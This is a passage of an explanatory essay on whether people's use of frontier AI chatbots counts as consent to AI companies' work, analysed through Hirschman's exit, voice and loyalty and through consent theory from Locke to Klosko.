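# Switching between AI providers versus leaving frontier AI altogether

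## Leaving one AI company and leaving frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A small number of companies compete to sell these models, so a customer who dislikes one company can go to another. Suppose a user pays for ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, and cancels the subscription over something OpenAI has done. The payments stop, and so do the conversations if the user stops logging in, but it is harder to say what else the user has left. If they open an account with a rival the same evening, they have changed supplier and kept roughly the same product. Even a user who gives up chatbots altogether may still apply for a job at a firm that uses one to sort applications, and the companies go on building more powerful models in either case.

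The difference matters because of an argument about consent. According to this argument, the public has agreed to what the AI companies are doing, because more than a billion people use their products and nobody forces them to. The argument requires that people be able to leave, so much depends on whether they can leave frontier AI altogether or only a particular company.

### Four ways of leaving

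"Leaving" could mean any of four things here, and they differ in who is able to choose them.

| Option | What it is | Who can choose it | What carries on regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | Leaving one AI provider for a rival | Any user | The user's reliance on a frontier developer; all frontier development |
| Abstaining | Using no frontier AI while its development continues | An individual, at a cost that varies with job and circumstances | Frontier development and its effects on the abstainer |
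| Full exit | Reaching a point where frontier AI development no longer affects you, whether or not you use it | No individual acting alone | Possibly the development itself, but only for other people |
| Collective halt | A law or agreement that stops or pauses frontier development by all developers | Governments, or the developers together | The models that already exist, and their effects |

A few cases are borderline. Many people use several rival providers at once, which economists call multi-homing, and they can switch just by dropping one app and opening another more often. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Someone who runs one at home no longer uses any company's servers but still depends on a developer having trained it, so this is closer to switching than to abstaining.

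People most easily overlook the gap between abstaining and full exit. Data & Society's *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* collects examples of people trying to keep AI and screens at a distance: phone-free gatherings, "analog bags" of offline activities, and office workers who resist AI tools. It also mentions rideshare drivers in California who have begun to organise against self-driving cars. Self-driving cars are a different technology from chatbots, but the drivers' position illustrates the gap. A driver can refuse to ride in a self-driving car and still lose the job to one, because the driver's income depends on what passengers do.

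Frontier models reach people who never chose them in a similar way. On 28 October 2026 Google's parent company, Alphabet, said that its AI models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute through the interfaces that businesses use to build the models into their own software. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this was more than four times the level of a year earlier. Customers of those businesses may be using Google's models without knowing it. On the same day Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called its strongest frontier model, and at first let only a group of trusted cybersecurity defenders use it. Ordinary subscribers have no access to Carbon that they could cancel, but any effect it has on the security of the internet will still reach them.

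A common harm is a harm or risk that falls on people whichever provider they use, and even if they use none. Data centres are one source of such harms. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, cites International Energy Agency figures showing that data centres' electricity demand rose 17% worldwide in 2025, while electricity demand overall grew 3%. Residents who live beside a proposed data centre face the same questions about it whichever chatbot they prefer. The largest alleged common harm is human extinction. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, a polemic against the companies, reports that Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, puts the probability of AI killing everyone at 20%. Whatever the true probability, cancelling a subscription does not change a person's own share of the risk.

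A collective halt would stop new and more capable models, but existing ones would go on sorting job applications and drawing electricity. So a halt is not the same as full exit, even for the people who most want a halt. It is also different from one company stopping alone. Anthropic, which makes Claude, refused to let the US government use its models for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control, and in February 2026 the government banned it from federal contracts. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, other AI companies, notably OpenAI, quickly offered to do what Anthropic would not. That dispute was about particular uses of AI rather than building it, but a developer that paused its research alone would face the same problem, since its rivals could carry on.

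Individuals, including employees of AI companies, can therefore only press for a halt. In October 2025, a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. Two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed it (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

### The companies and their users

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In December 2026 the main American ones are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Several Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, build models near that level, and some of them publish their models' weights. Hardly anyone outside industry competes with these firms, so a user who would rather rely on a university or a public body has little to switch to. Daly cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which found that industry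 produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025.

OpenAI has the most users. Adam Fry, its head of consumer products, said at a company event in New York on 2 November that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, 200 million more than two months before, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. A month later OpenAI said it had over 1.2 billion weekly users, more than 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays a Bloomberg story. In February 2026 the company had claimed 900 million weekly users, more than 50 million individual subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users.

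Google comes next. Its Gemini app had more than a billion monthly users by late October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to Rijo's report on Alphabet's results. Growth on this scale is unusual even for consumer technology. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compared the main American chatbots with the big social networks, counting from each one's launch day, and found that Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion users.

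These are the companies' own counts, and they can't be added together. OpenAI counts weekly users while Google counts monthly users, which produces a higher number, and anyone who uses both apps is counted twice. Rijo also reports figures from the measurement firm Comscore, which are a better guide to how concentrated the market is. Of the prompts that Americans typed into seven AI assistants in June 2026, half went to ChatGPT and 30% to Gemini. These shares are approximate because Comscore did not disclose the size of its panel or a margin of error, but they suggest that two companies handled about four fifths of the traffic and that a typical American who switches is probably moving to or from one of them.

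About one in seven people worldwide use ChatGPT, the most popular frontier AI product, in a given week. Only about one in twelve of those users pays for it, so the user at the start of this section, who has a subscription to cancel, is in a small minority. Users who don't pay can take only their attention and their data elsewhere.

### Exit, voice, loyalty and tacit consent

The usual terms for this subject come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving an organisation, as when a customer buys elsewhere, a member resigns or an employee quits. Voice means trying to change the organisation from within, by complaining, protesting or voting. Loyalty is an attachment to the organisation that delays exit and can keep people complaining when they might otherwise have left. Hirschman mainly wanted to know when each of these makes a failing organisation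 improve.

Switching and abstaining are both exits from a company, but it is much less obvious that either is an exit from frontier AI. Truthdig ends by urging readers to boycott AI, join protests and call their elected representatives. In Hirschman's terms, a boycott is exit, while protests and phone calls are voice. Of the two, only voice could lead to a collective halt, because that requires a law or an agreement.

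Voice only works if someone listens, though, and a chatbot's users have no vote in the company that runs it. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that OpenAI was planning a way for wide swaths of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board. Truthdig, which quotes the interview, says OpenAI did not do this and lists a board drawn mostly from business. Daly argues more generally, under the heading "Freedom, But Not Influence", that having considerable freedom to choose among the options on a screen is different from having a say in how the technology works and where it belongs.

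Tacit consent, an older idea from political philosophy, is consent inferred from conduct, such as staying in a place or using a service, rather than from an explicit promise. John Locke used it in the seventeenth century to explain why people who had never sworn allegiance to a government might still owe it obedience. He thought even a traveller on the highway had tacitly consented to the laws of the place. The idea has an obvious appeal for a company with a billion users, hardly any of whom have ever said they agree to the development of frontier AI.

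### The claim that use is consent

In a 2024 *Vox* article, the journalist Sigal Samuel described the claim that "our use is our consent" as one objection to the argument that the public never agreed to what the major AI companies are doing. ChatGPT had reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and journalists, coders and busy parents were finding uses for chatbots. Samuel wrote that some people take this use as proof of consent.

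The claim is stronger than its critics tend to acknowledge. Twelve times as many people now use ChatGPT every week as in those first two months, and weekly users include people who keep coming back long after the novelty has worn off. Most of them pay nothing and have signed no long contract. What people do is also often better evidence than what they tell pollsters. Truthdig objects that the companies have never asked the public whether it wants their chatbots. A defender of the claim could reply that people show they want them by opening the app.

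Samuel rejected the claim for three reasons. First, consent normally means informed consent, and Samuel doubted that many people knew, for instance, that generative AI used so much energy that Google and Microsoft were going back on their climate pledges. Second, people take up technologies they would rather avoid because they fear falling behind at work, as Samuel did with the social network X, which journalists treat as part of the job. Third, even if using an AI system counts as consenting to that system, it does not mean consenting to the larger project of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Samuel described as a general-purpose reasoning machine that outstrips humans.

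Some of these reasons are stronger than others. The argument from ignorance was probably strongest in 2024 and weakens as the public learns more. Americans now hear a great deal about AI's drawbacks. Truthdig cites a 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which half of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and just 10% were more excited than concerned. If people know the drawbacks and keep using the products, ignorance explains less of their behaviour. The survey also poses another problem for the claim, because it suggests that many people use AI while disliking where it is going.

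Only some users are under pressure to use AI. A programmer whose employer expects AI-assisted output is under pressure, but a parent who has a chatbot write the shopping list is not. The argument that pressure invalidates consent therefore applies to the programmer but not to the parent.

The argument from scope seems the strongest, because it would still apply to a well-informed user under no pressure. Its weakness is Samuel's distinction between AGI and narrow AI, meaning systems built for one specific task. Samuel counted help with copy-editing and coding as narrow AI, but people mostly get that help from general-purpose models, the same ones the companies are trying to make more powerful, and subscriptions help pay for the next round of development. So a defender could say that anyone who pays for copy-editing is knowingly supporting the pursuit of AGI. One could equally conclude that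 the companies bundle the help with that pursuit, and that buying a bundle is poor evidence of wanting everything in it.

If using a product shows consent, the six in seven people who do not open ChatGPT in a given week have not consented by using it. Even after adding the users of every rival, a large part of humanity would not have consented this way, yet these people still live with the common harms. A defender of the companies might argue that nobody's consent is needed, since carmakers do not ask permission of everyone who breathes exhaust fumes, and societies deal with the fumes by passing laws. This is a serious position, but it relies on government rules instead of users' choices and gives up the idea that the public has already agreed.

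The claim that people who use chatbots consent to what the AI companies are doing depends on those people having been free to leave. If the freedom to switch is enough, competition between OpenAI, Google and others already provides it. If people must also be able to abstain without losing much, whether they were free to leave will vary from person to person. Nobody currently has full exit, and no user can choose a collective halt alone. The remaining question is which of these options a person must have had, and turned down, for using a chatbot to count as consent.

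## Hirschman on when leaving a firm corrects it

Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* concludes that customers' departures correct a firm only under certain conditions, and AI companies seem to meet some of them and not others. A defender of the AI companies could say that switching is all the exit anyone needs, because a company that treats its users badly will lose them to a rival, and the loss will force it to improve. Users would then already have power over the companies, even without a vote in them. Whether that is true depends on what happens inside a firm after its customers leave, which is largely what Hirschman's book is about.

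### How departures repair a firm

In chapter 2 Hirschman imagines a firm whose product gets worse while its price and costs stay the same. The managers have become careless, but they could fix the problem if they tried. Some customers notice the decline and buy elsewhere, so revenue drops. The managers see the drop, look for the cause and correct it. The departing customers don't have to complain, or even care whether the firm recovers.

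Every step can fail. Managers may ignore a very small loss of revenue, and a very large one may bankrupt the firm before any repair takes effect, so the loss has to be somewhere in between. Hirschman therefore thought a firm does best with a mixture of alert customers, who leave soon after quality falls, and inert ones, who stay. Take a firm with 100 customers. If all of them are alert, it could lose them all in one bad month. If none are, revenue doesn't fall and the managers learn nothing. If 20 are alert and 80 inert, the firm loses a fifth of its revenue, which should worry the managers, but keeps enough to pay for the repair.

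The mechanism works because most customers are inert. They stay after the product gets worse, either because they aren't paying attention or because moving is too much bother. Someone who treats competition as the public's check on AI companies, and also treats staying with a company as agreement to what it does, has to assume that the same people are both inert and consenting.

Revenue is another weak point. Hirschman's book grew out of a puzzle about the Nigerian railways, which performed badly for years despite strong competition from lorries. Customers left, but public money made up for the lost fares, and those who left were often the people who would have complained loudest (chapter 4). Investors' money may similarly make up for a frontier developer's lost revenue, at least for some years. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, so OpenAI loses no subscription fee when one of them leaves. OpenAI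 presumably still wants to keep these users, since it may hope to earn money from them later, but the link between a departure and a fall in revenue is looser than in Hirschman's example.

### Firms that share a fault

In a part of chapter 2 headed "Competition as collusive behavior", Hirschman turns from the case where only one firm has gone wrong and asks what happens when all its rivals have gone wrong in the same way.

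Suppose three firms have 100 customers each and sell a product with the same fault. In one month the fault drives 20 customers away from each firm. These customers don't know that the rival products are no better, so ten from each firm go to one rival and ten to the other. Each firm therefore gains 20 customers and ends the month with 100. Sixty of the 300 customers have left their supplier, but no firm's revenue has changed. The same thing can happen the next month, with some of the same people.

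If only the first firm had the fault, it would fall to 80 customers while the others rose to 110 each, and its managers would soon know something was wrong. If a single monopolist with the same fault served all 300 customers, the 60 unhappy ones would have no rival to try, and some would complain to the monopolist, which could fix the fault. Hirschman concluded that when all the firms share a fault, customers might do better if the firms merged.

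Hirschman conceded that a whole industry is unlikely to decline evenly and all at once. A more realistic case is a new product whose faults and side effects appear only with use. Buyers try one brand after another, encouraged by each maker's claims, and the pressure to fix the faults builds late or not at all. This suits the makers, because customers looking for a better brand are not complaining. The makers therefore all have an interest in maintaining competition, and Hirschman thought they might even collude to do so, although firms ordinarily collude to reduce it.

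The argument also applies to faults that nobody knows how to fix. Competition keeps customers believing that some other brand must be free of the fault, whereas a monopolist's customers would learn to live with it and look for satisfaction elsewhere. Hirschman saw something similar in politics, where radical critics complain that the main parties offer no real choice. He doubted that citizens would necessarily achieve more without party competition, but agreed that such competition can turn a potential revolt into mild annoyance with whoever is in office.

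In a later essay, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty: Further Reflections* (Hirschman, 1980), first published in 1974, Hirschman identified conditions that make this kind of circulation especially harmful. His example is day care for small children. Parents find its quality hard to judge, and suppliers don't really know how to do it well either, because demand arrived before the knowledge of how to meet it. Such suppliers need detailed information, but a customer who leaves silently gives them very little. If dissatisfied customers merely circulate, a supplier may not even learn that they are dissatisfied. Chatbots fit this description fairly well, because hundreds of millions of people took them up before anyone knew much about how daily use would affect work, schooling or friendships.

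An obvious objection to the three-firm example is that any competent subscription business counts departures separately from arrivals and asks people why they are leaving, so its managers would see the 20 go. They would also have a reason to fix the fault, which is the usual argument for competition and a good one. A firm that fixed the fault, and could prove it, would keep its own 20 customers and still receive ten from each rival. It would end the month with 120 customers, and the other two would have 90 each.

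Leaving doesn't correct a firm, though, when customers can't tell that it has fixed the fault, or when no firm can fix the fault alone. Many of the common harms of frontier AI seem to be of the second kind. If one developer stopped building more powerful models while the rest carried on, its customers would be hardly any safer than everyone else's, so it would have nothing extra to offer the 20 who were thinking of leaving.

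People who give up the product altogether send a signal that switchers don't. If five of each firm's 20 leavers abstained and the rest switched, every firm would end the month with 95 customers. But new customers can hide this loss. For instance, ChatGPT's growth in autumn 2026 doesn't show how many people gave it up in that period.

### Goods and evils that nobody can leave

In chapter 7, Hirschman turns to cases where people can't stop thinking about a product once they stop buying it, the way they usually can with a brand of toothpaste. He starts with public goods, such as national defence, which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. People can't avoid consuming them unless they leave the community that provides them. The same is true of public evils, and one person's good may be another's evil. His examples are police dogs and atomic bombs, which some citizens want plenty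 of and others don't want at all.

Some goods that look private are partly public. Parents can move a child from a public school to a private one, but "full exit is impossible" because the family still lives among people educated in public schools, and the quality of that education affects their lives. Frontier AI is similar, since people who abstain from it still live among its users.

An ordinary customer can ignore how leaving affects the firm, but people who can't fully exit have to ask whether leaving will make things worse, because they will have to live with the result. They may do better to stay and complain even when a rival offers something better. If they do leave, they still have a reason to speak up, so they are choosing between complaining from inside and complaining from outside. Hirschman noticed that people can also use this reasoning as an excuse for staying. Writing during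 the Vietnam War, he described officials who opposed a policy but never resigned, because the worse the policy became, the more they felt needed inside. A safety researcher at a frontier AI developer could reason the same way, and might be right.

*Exit, Voice, and the State* (Hirschman, 1978) contains examples of people who could leave more completely. The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss described how Nambikuara families in central Brazil who were unhappy with a chief would join another band that they thought better managed, which is close to switching. Among the Kayapó, also in central Brazil, the losers of a formal fight had to leave the village, and a breakaway group could set up on its own. This is closer to full exit, and it was possible because unoccupied land could feed them. Hirschman thought that regular exit of both sorts helped to prevent large, centralised states from forming.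 Someone who wants to escape the effects of frontier AI has no obvious equivalent of the unoccupied land.

Hirschman also warned in the 1978 essay that more exit is not always better. Montesquieu, the eighteenth-century French philosopher, hoped that merchants' ability to move their wealth abroad would restrain arbitrary rulers. Hirschman replied that in the twentieth century the rich often used the same ability to block reforms, such as taxes on their privileges. Exit gives power to whoever can leave, whatever their aims. AI companies may find it easier to leave a country than its citizens do. If so, a government that tried to halt frontier development alone might face threats from those companies to move abroad.

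### When people complain instead

Hirschman believed that easy exit has two opposite effects on voice, which he tries to balance in chapter 7. People are less willing to complain when they can leave, but managers take complaints more seriously when they know the people complaining could leave. So voice works best when exit is possible but not too easy or too attractive.

Loyalty can help correct a firm because loyal customers stay long enough to complain, often believing they can influence it, and can still threaten to leave. Hirschman argued that loyalty is most useful where it looks least rational, between organisations so alike that members could easily switch. Without loyalty, such organisations would lose their critics at the first disappointment. This is likely to happen with AI assistants, since the users surveyed in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) already had nearly three each on average.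 A boycott combines leaving and complaining, because boycotters leave but promise to return if the company changes.

Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (2006) models part of Hirschman's argument as a game. Exit and voice are both costly in the model. An organisation's leaders can prevent exit by changing policy, and voice gives members a share of what the two sides gain from avoiding it. If voice works this way, members will get little from it when their leaving would not hurt the leaders. Threatening to switch AI providers would then give customers little bargaining power over a fault that all the companies share, because each company can expect to gain roughly as many customers as it loses.

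The political theorist Brian Barry pointed out in 1974 that Hirschman had treated two separate decisions as one. People decide whether to leave and also whether to speak up, so they can stay and keep quiet, as most users of most products probably do. Some are content and others think complaining is pointless, but user numbers don't show how many are in each group.

Hirschman revised the theory several times. The book had treated exit as generally costless unless loyalty discouraged it, but in the 1974 essay Hirschman admitted taking this too much for granted. A manufacturer that has spent time and money teaching a supplier to make a special part would have to spend both again to teach a new one, so it has good reason to argue with its current supplier before switching. A business that has built its software around one developer's model may be in the same position.

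Individual users can also find it hard to leave a provider. When OpenAI decided to retire GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, users who had grown attached to it protested online under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) explains the protest in Hirschman's terms. These users relied on ChatGPT for work or study and didn't believe their companion could move to another provider, so they could only complain. The paper recommends that companies keep archives of old models or offer optional access to them, which would give such users back a kind of exit. The protest is good evidence that difficulty in leaving can produce voice. But the protesters wanted to keep a product, so we can learn little from them about whether people will speak up over common harms.

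Hirschman was more hopeful on that question in his 1974 essay than in the book. He had assumed that voice is a chore that people leave to others when they can. But people plainly wanted to take part in the protests of 1970, after American troops entered Cambodia and National Guardsmen shot students at Kent State University. Hirschman suggested that working for a public cause can feel like the next best thing to winning it. This is most likely where the public interest is at stake. Customers will leave if a company's food tastes worse or its cars are ugly, but some will protest if the food endangers health or the cars are unsafe. Likewise, a chatbot's dull prose should drive users to a rival, while fears about jobs or extinction should lead some of them to join a demonstration or contact a legislator.

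Shareholders' behavior offered some support for this. Wall Street usually advised investors who disliked a company's management to sell. But when American universities became concerned about pollution and racial discrimination around 1970, they generally kept their shares and tried to change company policy. The 1974 essay quotes *The Ethical Investor*, a book that came out of the debate at Yale. The book recommended selling only after other attempts to correct a serious wrong had failed, and it warned of "illusions about moral purity". Someone who cancels a chatbot subscription to escape a shared harm could be under the same illusion, though they may have other good reasons to cancel.

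Hirschman also came to doubt that exit generally weakens voice. A study of rural Italy before the First World War, which both of the 1970s essays cite, had supported the older view by finding stronger socialist voting and more labour militancy in provinces from which few people emigrated. But in 1989, East Germans fled to West Germany in large numbers while others protested in Leipzig and other cities, and together they brought down the regime. *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (Hirschman, 1993) responds to the sociologist Detlef Pollack's criticism that these events contradicted the model, and describes a more complicated relationship in which leaving and protesting could reinforce each other. Some demonstrators chanted that they wanted out and others that they were staying. People who quit an AI company may therefore still contribute to a campaign against it.

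People can also use voice without protesting. *Exit and voice* (Hirschman, 2008), an entry in an economics dictionary, distinguishes vertical voice, which people address to those in charge, from horizontal voice, the opinions they exchange with one another. Horizontal voice needs no organiser and takes almost no effort, and opinion polls record it. The worries about AI that Americans report to pollsters are horizontal voice, and some of the people who report them use AI themselves.

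### A numerical illustration

Someone can use a product and dislike what its makers are doing without contradiction. The invented numbers below illustrate how.

A user chooses between two AI providers. Provider A is worth 30 to this user and provider B is worth 28, and switching from A to B costs 5. Abstaining while everyone else uses AI costs 20, perhaps because colleagues with AI get more done. Frontier development also imposes a common harm. A collective halt removes both the products and the harm, so it is worth 0. (A real halt would be messier, since existing models would remain.)

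| Option | Calculation | If the common harm is 40 | If the common harm is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay with A | 30 − harm | −10 | 20 |
| Switch to B | 28 − 5 − harm | −17 | 13 |
| Abstain | −20 − harm | −60 | −30 |
| Collective halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The user stays with A in both cases, because the common harm reduces the value of all three options the user can choose alone by the same amount. But with a common harm of 40, the user would prefer a halt, worth 0, to staying with A, worth −10. With a common harm of 10, the user would much rather keep AI. An observer who sees only that the user stays with A can't tell which case this is.

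Switching can reveal that a provider has got worse. If A's value fell from 30 to 20, the user would move to B, which is worth 23 after the cost of switching. This is Hirschman's mechanism from chapter 2, and it would work equally well whether the common harm was 10 or 400. Making it easier to abstain would not help the observer either. Even if abstaining cost nothing, the user would get −40 from it when the harm was 40, and would still stay with A.

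All this assumes that one person's choice doesn't change the common harm. Suppose instead that a billion people use AI and each contributes an equal share of the harm. A self-interested user will still ignore their share, because their use adds only 40 billionths to the harm they suffer themselves. A user who cared equally about everybody would multiply that by a billion, get 40, and weigh it against the 50 they gain by using A rather than abstaining. They would keep using AI, but would stop if the common harm rose to 60. So when very conscientious people use AI, that does suggest they put the harm below 50. But they would prefer a halt if the harm were above 30, so between 30 and 50 even they would use AI while wanting it stopped.

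These numbers don't show how large the harm is, so defenders of the companies can't cite a billion users as evidence that it is small. Critics also can't assume that those users secretly want a halt.

### How well AI companies fit the theory

Hirschman was writing about organisations in decline, whereas AI models are improving quickly, and many of the alleged common harms come from their success. Falling revenue might prompt managers who had let quality slip to fix it, but managers who build more powerful models are doing what they set out to do. Hirschman's second version of the shared fault, a new product whose side effects emerge through use, therefore fits AI better than the first. The 1974 essay lists cars, some drugs and the pesticide DDT among the products that people came to doubt after long accepting them. If a farmer had switched to another brand of DDT, the neighbours would still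 have had DDT in their rivers.

A more serious mismatch is that, in the argument about shared faults, firms go on as before because nobody has told them that anything is wrong, whereas leaders of AI companies have talked publicly about the dangers for years. Elon Musk has even given a numerical estimate of the chance of extinction. These leaders may instead lack a way to act on the dangers without handing the work to a rival. If so, more complaints to any one company will achieve less than Hirschman's theory might suggest, and voice would be more effective if directed at governments or at getting the companies to agree with one another.

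The rivals may also not share the fault that a particular user objects to. When OpenAI offered to do the government work that Anthropic had refused, a ChatGPT user who objected had somewhere better to go, and OpenAI could learn something from the departure. It is much less clear that any frontier developer is better than the rest on electricity demand or the risk of extinction. How similarly the companies' models behave has to be measured. Whether switching can correct the AI companies therefore depends on the complaint.

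Hirschman's theory explains how organisations recover from their failings, but it doesn't address consent, or what gives anyone the right to hold power. Even if exit led a company to fix every fault, the company could still make decisions that affect billions of people who never authorised it to. The political philosopher Michael Walzer objected to the argument that power over people is justified because they can leave, and his objection would apply to a responsive company as much as to a negligent one.

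## What consent theory requires of an exit

For more than three centuries, philosophers have argued about whether people consent to a government by staying under it, and much of the argument concerns how easy leaving must be for staying to count as consent. AI companies aren't governments, but anyone who treats the use of their products as consent is also inferring agreement from the fact that people stayed.

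### Locke's traveller and Hume's passenger

Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people are naturally free, that only their own consent can put them under a government, and that fathers can't consent for their children. Hardly anyone swears allegiance, so in section 119 he relied on tacit consent, which he thought people gave by owning land in a country, lodging there for a week, travelling on its highways, or even just being there.

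People who borrow the idea of this consent tend to overlook its limits. It obliges a person to obey the laws only while they use the land or the road. Under section 121, a landowner who has given no other consent may sell the land and join another commonwealth, or found a new one with others on land that nobody possesses. Someone who has expressly promised allegiance may not leave unless the government collapses or formally cuts them off. In section 122, Locke denied that living quietly under a country's laws makes anyone a member of it, so a foreigner who lives there for a lifetime owes obedience throughout but remains a foreigner.

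Even if Locke was right that using a highway counts as tacit consent, a ChatGPT user would only have to follow OpenAI's rules while using ChatGPT, and would owe OpenAI nothing after closing the account. This is much less than agreeing to OpenAI's plans. Locke also assumed that people could leave for another commonwealth or for vacant land, and only the first resembles anything an AI user can do.

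David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), replied that staying implies consent only where people think the matter depends on their choice. Most people, he argued, believe they owe allegiance from birth, so they haven't chosen it by staying. Many couldn't leave anyway, such as a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. Hume compared saying that this peasant freely chooses to stay with saying that a man who was carried onto a ship asleep accepts the captain's authority by remaining aboard, when he would drown if he jumped off. Hume also thought that if settlers left for an uninhabited region, their prince would still claim them as subjects, so Locke's second way out would not free them.

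Hume called consent the best and most sacred foundation a government could have, and objected only that governments hardly ever have it. He thought the truest case of tacit consent was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and its laws.

Most chatbot users seem closer to that foreigner than to the man on the ship. They chose to open their accounts, usually after hearing a good deal about the product, and they can close them. The ship is a better comparison for employees whose firm built AI into their jobs after hiring them, and for anyone exposed to the shared harms, which they can't escape whatever they do. Hume's point about belief applies to AI too. Many people think that powerful AI is coming whether they use it or not. When these people open a chatbot, they are deciding how to live with powerful AI, and they don't think they are deciding whether anyone should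 build it.

### When silence counts as agreement

Hume showed that some people who stay haven't consented, but he gave no general test for consent. A. John Simmons's *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979) supplies one. To consent, in Simmons's sense, is to give someone else a right to act where normally only you are free to act, and to take on an obligation not to interfere. You have to do this voluntarily, knowingly and intentionally. Tacit consent is the same act, performed by keeping quiet.

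Simmons's example is a company board that normally meets on Thursdays. The chairman announces that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday at eight, that everyone must attend, and asks for objections. Nobody speaks. The members have now consented to the change as firmly as if they had shouted "aye", because the situation met five conditions:

1. It plainly called for consent, and the members knew this.
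2. They had a reasonable period in which to object, and knew how to do so.
3. They knew when that period ended.
4. The way of objecting was reasonable and fairly easy.
5. Objecting would not have had extremely harmful consequences for them.

The first three conditions rule out silence that comes from misunderstanding. The other two rule out silence from people who understand but can't object or don't dare to. If the chairman requires objectors to chop off an arm, or the board's traditions require them to do a perfect back handspring, silence doesn't show consent. But a member who keeps quiet for fear of a minor loss, such as losing a lift to the station, has still consented.

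In Plato's *Crito*, the Laws of Athens tell Socrates that any adult Athenian who dislikes them may leave with all his property, and that whoever stays has agreed to obey. The political theorist Joseph Tussman defended a choice of this kind, arguing that an unpleasant alternative doesn't make a decision involuntary. Simmons was less sure that a state could make residence meet all five conditions. People value their homes, families and friends, which they can't take with them, more than their movable property. Emigration may therefore be a disaster, "if only a small one", and a state that offers nothing better fails the fifth condition. Simmons concluded that in most modern states only a tiny minority have consented to the government at all.

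Simmons also distinguished consent as an act from consent as an attitude of approval, which matters when people cite usage figures. Whether someone likes ChatGPT doesn't show whether they have consented to anything. Even if a billion weekly users meant that a billion people approve of frontier AI, it wouldn't follow that they had given AI companies a right to do what they do.

Tacit consent still has defenders. In *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, Davis (2017) answers Simmons by reading Locke as a lawyer might, treating tacit consent as a reasonable presumption of actual consent that evidence can rebut. This seems a fair way to treat a chatbot user we know nothing else about, at least regarding the provider's rules. But if a user keeps a subscription and also signs a petition against superintelligence, the petition presumably rebuts the presumption that they consent to frontier development.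 In *Tacit Consent and Political Legitimacy*, Cíbik (2022) defines tacit consent by the absence of active dissent instead of by residence.

On that definition, the AI companies would have a problem with some people but not others. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, reports that more than 133,000 people signed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. They have dissented about as actively as private citizens can, but they are very few compared with a billion users. Most of the rest have said nothing in public, and it's hard to know what their silence means because nobody has put a question to them the way the chairman did.

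### Beran's hospital and Klosko's gunman

Harry Beran's *The Consent Theory of Political Obligation* (1987) defends consent theory by asking what a state would have to offer before staying in it counted as consent. Beran starts from the liberal assumption that normal adults can run their own lives and have a right to do so, in politics as elsewhere, and infers that nobody has authority over them without their consent. He proposes making the choice between consenting and leaving explicit, and adding more ways to refuse. People could emigrate, a group concentrated in one area could secede, and those who still objected could move to a territory reserved for dissenters.

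Beran thought a choice between consenting and leaving is free enough to bind people. He gave two examples, which Klosko (1991) restates in *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation*. In one, a patient who will die without hospital treatment promises to follow the hospital's rules in order to get it. In the other, an innocent defendant agrees to pay an expensive lawyer's fee because she will otherwise go to prison for murder. Their promises bind even though both people act under terrible pressure. Beran thought they bind because being able to make such promises gives people more options.

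Klosko accepted both verdicts but rejected the explanation. If a gunman threatens to shoot someone unless she promises to bring $10,000 the next day, making the promise also adds to her options, yet it doesn't bind her. Klosko argued that the cases differ in who caused the predicament. The hospital didn't make the patient ill. If it had infected him with a virus that only it could cure, and then demanded half his income for life, his agreement wouldn't bind him. Klosko's requirement, which he called independence, is that the party seeking the promise must not have created the predicament in order to get it. A state that tells its eighteen-year-olds to consent or emigrate doesn't meet this requirement, because they had no predicament until it made the demand.

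Klosko also found Beran's additional exit options inadequate. Moving to a dissenters' territory has all the drawbacks of emigrating and carries a stigma. Secession helps only people who live in an area where the majority also wants to secede.

Beran's proposals are a useful measure for AI because Beran supported consent theory and still thought the right to emigrate was not enough on its own. The nearest equivalent to secession in the AI market is probably running an open-weight model at home, which frees a user from a provider's rules but not from the effects of what frontier developers do next. A town or region could ban chatbots and become something like a dissenters' territory. But a dissenters' territory protects people from a government whose laws stop at a border, and many of the common harms of frontier AI cross borders.

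Klosko's test gives a less clear result. OpenAI didn't cause the late-night deadline or the confusing tax form that brings someone to ChatGPT, so in these cases it is like the hospital. A programmer who can't keep up without AI is in a different position, because the companies sell the tools that put the programmer's colleagues ahead. Klosko's test is about purpose, and the companies presumably sell these tools to make money, not to extract the programmer's consent. But he wanted to read the test broadly, so that a predicament could fail it even if it was only loosely connected to the later demand. The programmer seems to fall between the patient and the gunman's victim.

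### Lazar's argument about ease of exit

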